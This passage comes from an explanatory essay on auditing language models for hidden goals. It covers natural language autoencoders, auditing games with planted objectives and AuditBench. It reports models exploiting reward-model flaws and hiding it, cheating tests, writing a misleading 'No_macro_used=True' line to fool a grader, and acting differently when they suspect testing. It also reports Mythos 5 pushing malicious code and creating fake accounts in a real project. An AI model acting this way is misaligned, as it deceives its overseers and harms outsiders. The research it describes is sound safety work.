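But the feature for B would also be active during honest orders from B, and the aim of enriching B might have no feature, as Smith warned. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the features can have gaps that are hard to predict.

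### Were the neurons readable all along?

Some researchers now doubt that neurons mix unrelated concepts as much as the superposition hypothesis suggests. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

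If this holds for other models, auditors could study the network's own units and wouldn't have to trust a second network to divide up the activity correctly. That would be real progress on readability but would help less with tractability, because people would still have to work out what all the neurons do together. For example, a neuron that responds to late invoices could be part of an honest cost estimate or a scheme to favour B. XCON's maintainers had a similar problem, since they could read every rule but still had to work out what the rules did together.

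In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI instead changed how they trained the network. They forced nearly all the weights to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. They could then trace how small networks did simple tasks. For example, a piece of text in Python can open with a single or double quotation mark and has to close with the same kind. One network chose the right closing mark by detecting the opening mark, identifying its kind and copying that information to the end of the text.

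A person can follow each of those steps, but such networks need far more computing to match the ability of ordinary ones, and those OpenAI studied were tiny by current standards. AT&T similarly gave up expressive power when it chose a configuration language that couldn't express "not", and the result was a commercially useful product. Nobody has yet built a competitive language model this way, and matching quotation marks is a much simpler task than pursuing a goal.

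### Putting activity into words

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, describe activations in ordinary sentences. Training works like this:

1. A copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a short description of it.
2. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
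3. The closer the result is to the original, the more reward the verbaliser gets. The reconstructor learns from its errors at the same time.

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers first trained both copies using summaries of text, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised these to between 0.6 and 0.8, so converting activations into words and back still lost 20% to 40% of the variation between them.

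This procedure does not reward the verbaliser for writing true descriptions, or even sensible English, so the verbaliser could in principle develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

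An auditor could apply this method to the token where the purchasing agent marks an order `urgent`, and might read that the agent is looking for an excuse to order from B. Unlike a probe, the method could reveal this even if nobody had suspected B.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where the descriptions helped distinguish deliberate deception from something more innocent. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

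According to the descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 before it used the tool, and it relied on that earlier answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the output, also indicated that the model had used its earlier answer.

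In another test, they changed the descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change too. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. The model was then much more likely to give an odd number.

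This is considerably better evidence than a plausible sentence would be. It resembles Ward and colleagues' test for intention, except that the researchers changed the circumstances inside the model. But the technique worked only about half the time when they tried to change the model's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse".

### How much of a description is invented?

The descriptions also contain false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across several tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes. But they could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, because claims about what the model was thinking can't be looked up.

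*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether true descriptions can be told apart from false ones. In 40 conversations, the true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. The researchers then compared it with fluent descriptions that differed from it by one, two or four false claims. It won only 56% to 64% of those comparisons, and guessing would win 50%.

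Their explanation is that the training rewards whatever distinguishes one activation from another, which may not be what distinguishes a true account from a false one. "The agent chose B because the part is urgent" and "the agent chose B because the manager likes B" share most of their words. An auditor needs to know which is true, but the method is worst at this kind of distinction.

Training the verbaliser for longer doesn't obviously help. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that with more training, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but contained more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues propose training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that would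 fit a description, instead of on one activation at a time.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and improved results on auditing tasks with extensions such as drawing on several layers and positions in the text. The tasks included working out whether a hint had misled a model and catching a silent fabrication. They also found that long training could worsen performance on some of these tasks.

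But the descriptions can contain true information that a model has learned to hide. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied 4.7 million descriptions and found that verbalisers could recover words that models had learned to conceal. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens was nearly as good as describing them all, so the method needs much less computation if auditors choose the right 5%.

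A sensible auditor would treat a description as a tip. If it mentions B's missing delivery charge, somebody can check the invoices.

### A model that played to its marker

The best-known test of these tools is an auditing game that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others, who didn't know what it was, tried to find it.

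The goal concerned the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented a scientific literature about 52 supposed flaws in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on the documents, then taught it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide this.

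The researchers held back the other five biases to test whether the model had learned a goal or only 47 separate habits. The model exploited those five too, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. Learning only specific habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not explain this.

Four teams looked for the model's hidden goal. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all of them found it. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and experiments on the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the goal.

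The successful teams also had the training data, which included the invented papers, so interpretability alone may not explain the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier versions of this audit depended crucially on that access. They cite a study in which AI investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data and failed with one trained on text without the invented papers. The first autoencoder may have helped partly by letting the investigators search for those papers.

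They therefore reran the audit with AI investigators and various sets of tools. This time they trained both kinds of autoencoder only on general text. Investigators with natural language autoencoders could find the goal without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the investigator asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and then found a description that attributed the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

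Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected chocolate to the other quirks. In the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a feature for B's letterhead but none for why the letterhead matters.

The result has some limits. The natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented papers. It also worked only at the right layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model biases. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar system wouldn't know which layer to use.

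Investigators who could search only the early training text, which contained the invented papers, found those papers almost immediately, and natural language autoencoders gave them no further benefit.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One planted goal can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models for their benchmark, AuditBench, by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into an open model in four different ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, much like a preference for supplier B.

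The researchers planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, by a gentler or a stronger method. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and finally made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool:

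| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper writes the openings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's activity towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

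The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Having a model write the user's side of a conversation can expose what it learned in training. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the investigator had it write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked there, which led the investigator to compare how it treated people from different companies. None of the tools for studying internals helped in that case. A purchasing agent might similarly reveal a hidden goal by inventing an e-mail from a manager who wants to know how B is doing.

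Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the gentler training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Pushing models towards honesty did the most harm, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

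Still, sparse autoencoders sometimes made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. Chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, and adding features from a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8. Activation oracles, a related tool in which a language model answers questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. Having a helper write the openings of answers raised it to 15.

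Investigators also failed to use good evidence when they had it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. It read the features correctly without learning what the model was trying to do, just as someone could read MYCIN's tetracycline rule without learning that its purpose was to protect children's teeth.

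The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model. A stronger one might have done better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable models to use the tools better. The benchmark also came out before natural language autoencoders. But the scoring was generous in allowing ten guesses. For the purchasing agent, that would mean ten accusations to look into, most of them false.

These results don't mean that questioning always beats studying internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, in which people who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests. Success also depended on how the models learned their behaviour, with the average rate across tools ranging from 22.2% for the hardest models to 51.3% for the easiest. For the hardest, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

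Goals that arise in ordinary training could be even harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activity, whereas a natural goal might be spread more widely. On the other hand, the researchers trained their models to deny their planted goals, which could make those goals harder to find, and a natural goal needn't come with such training. It is unknown which effect is larger. Planted goals are still useful for testing because researchers know what the goal is and can count how often it is missed.

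### What auditors have found in real models

Evidence from released models avoids this problem, but researchers have no known answer to check their findings against. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers noticed that early versions sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a message entirely in English. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a Russian speaker, even before the message contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

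Nobody had planted that fault, and the explanation turned out to be right. But the fault is better described as a mistaken belief than as a hidden goal.

A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer. In training, the model had instructions not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added this line at the top:

`No_macro_used=True`

The descriptions of the activations contained reasoning about a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. Drew McDermott worried about programmers who fool themselves with hopeful names, but here a model apparently chose a false name to fool its reader. Anyone who read past the first line of the code could find the macro, but the reason for the line was visible only in the activations, not in anything the model wrote.

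Auditors also use these tools to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and looked for signs of this suspicion in the descriptions. In ordinary coding sessions, they found signs in two transcripts (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote down any such suspicion. Detecting unwritten suspicion would be valuable to a company whose purchasing agent behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested.

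The tool could also miss suspicions that the model had put in writing. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the tool detected less awareness than the model had expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens often did not include the relevant passage. Finding no suspicion with this method is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws on more than model internals to claim that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is "very unlikely" in its models. It gives four supporting arguments, including the alignment assessment and experience with earlier models. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

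*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that the need for internal evidence is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an overseer who reads only the text will see less of what happened. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and tracing its causes.

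### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

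The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so investigators wanted to know whether it had honestly mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, drew mainly on replays, direct questions and the model's written reasoning to find out. The replays went as follows:

1. They took the model's work up to the moment before the attack and had it condensed into a summary, as the system routinely does in long tasks.
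2. They added facts to the summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. They let the model carry on from there, with another program simulating the internet.
4. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

Debrief had studied its simulated pilot similarly, but by removing facts, whereas these investigators added them. With about four added facts, most of Mythos 5's responses described the attack as harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

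Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in a kind of motivated reasoning. If it had simply been mistaken about the maintainer, the extra facts should have stopped it. It also often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the investigators identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model continue.

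The investigators suspect that the underlying motive was to complete the task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they lacked information about the training and relied heavily on the model's own text. For anyone auditing a purchasing agent, the most worrying part is that the model's answers didn't match its actions. The agent could correctly explain why overpaying B would be wrong and still overpay B an hour later.

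Anthropic's interpretability team worked on the company's own analysis of the incident, according to Lindsey. Internal evidence could show what replays can't, such as whether the model had registered that the maintainer was real when it wrote the opposite. The misbehaviour itself usually comes to light in more ordinary ways, such as transcript searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned a broader set of roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

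Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 1% or less for Anthropic's newer Claude models. These low rates may overstate the improvement, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

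The investigators couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. More replays of the same kind won't easily settle it, because a model that recognises tests may recognise the replays too. A more direct check would be to suppress the internal signs of that recognition and run the exercises again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe doing this with Opus 4.6. They report that pushing the model's internal activity away from the idea of a test reduced the signs of suspicion in both the descriptions and the written reasoning.
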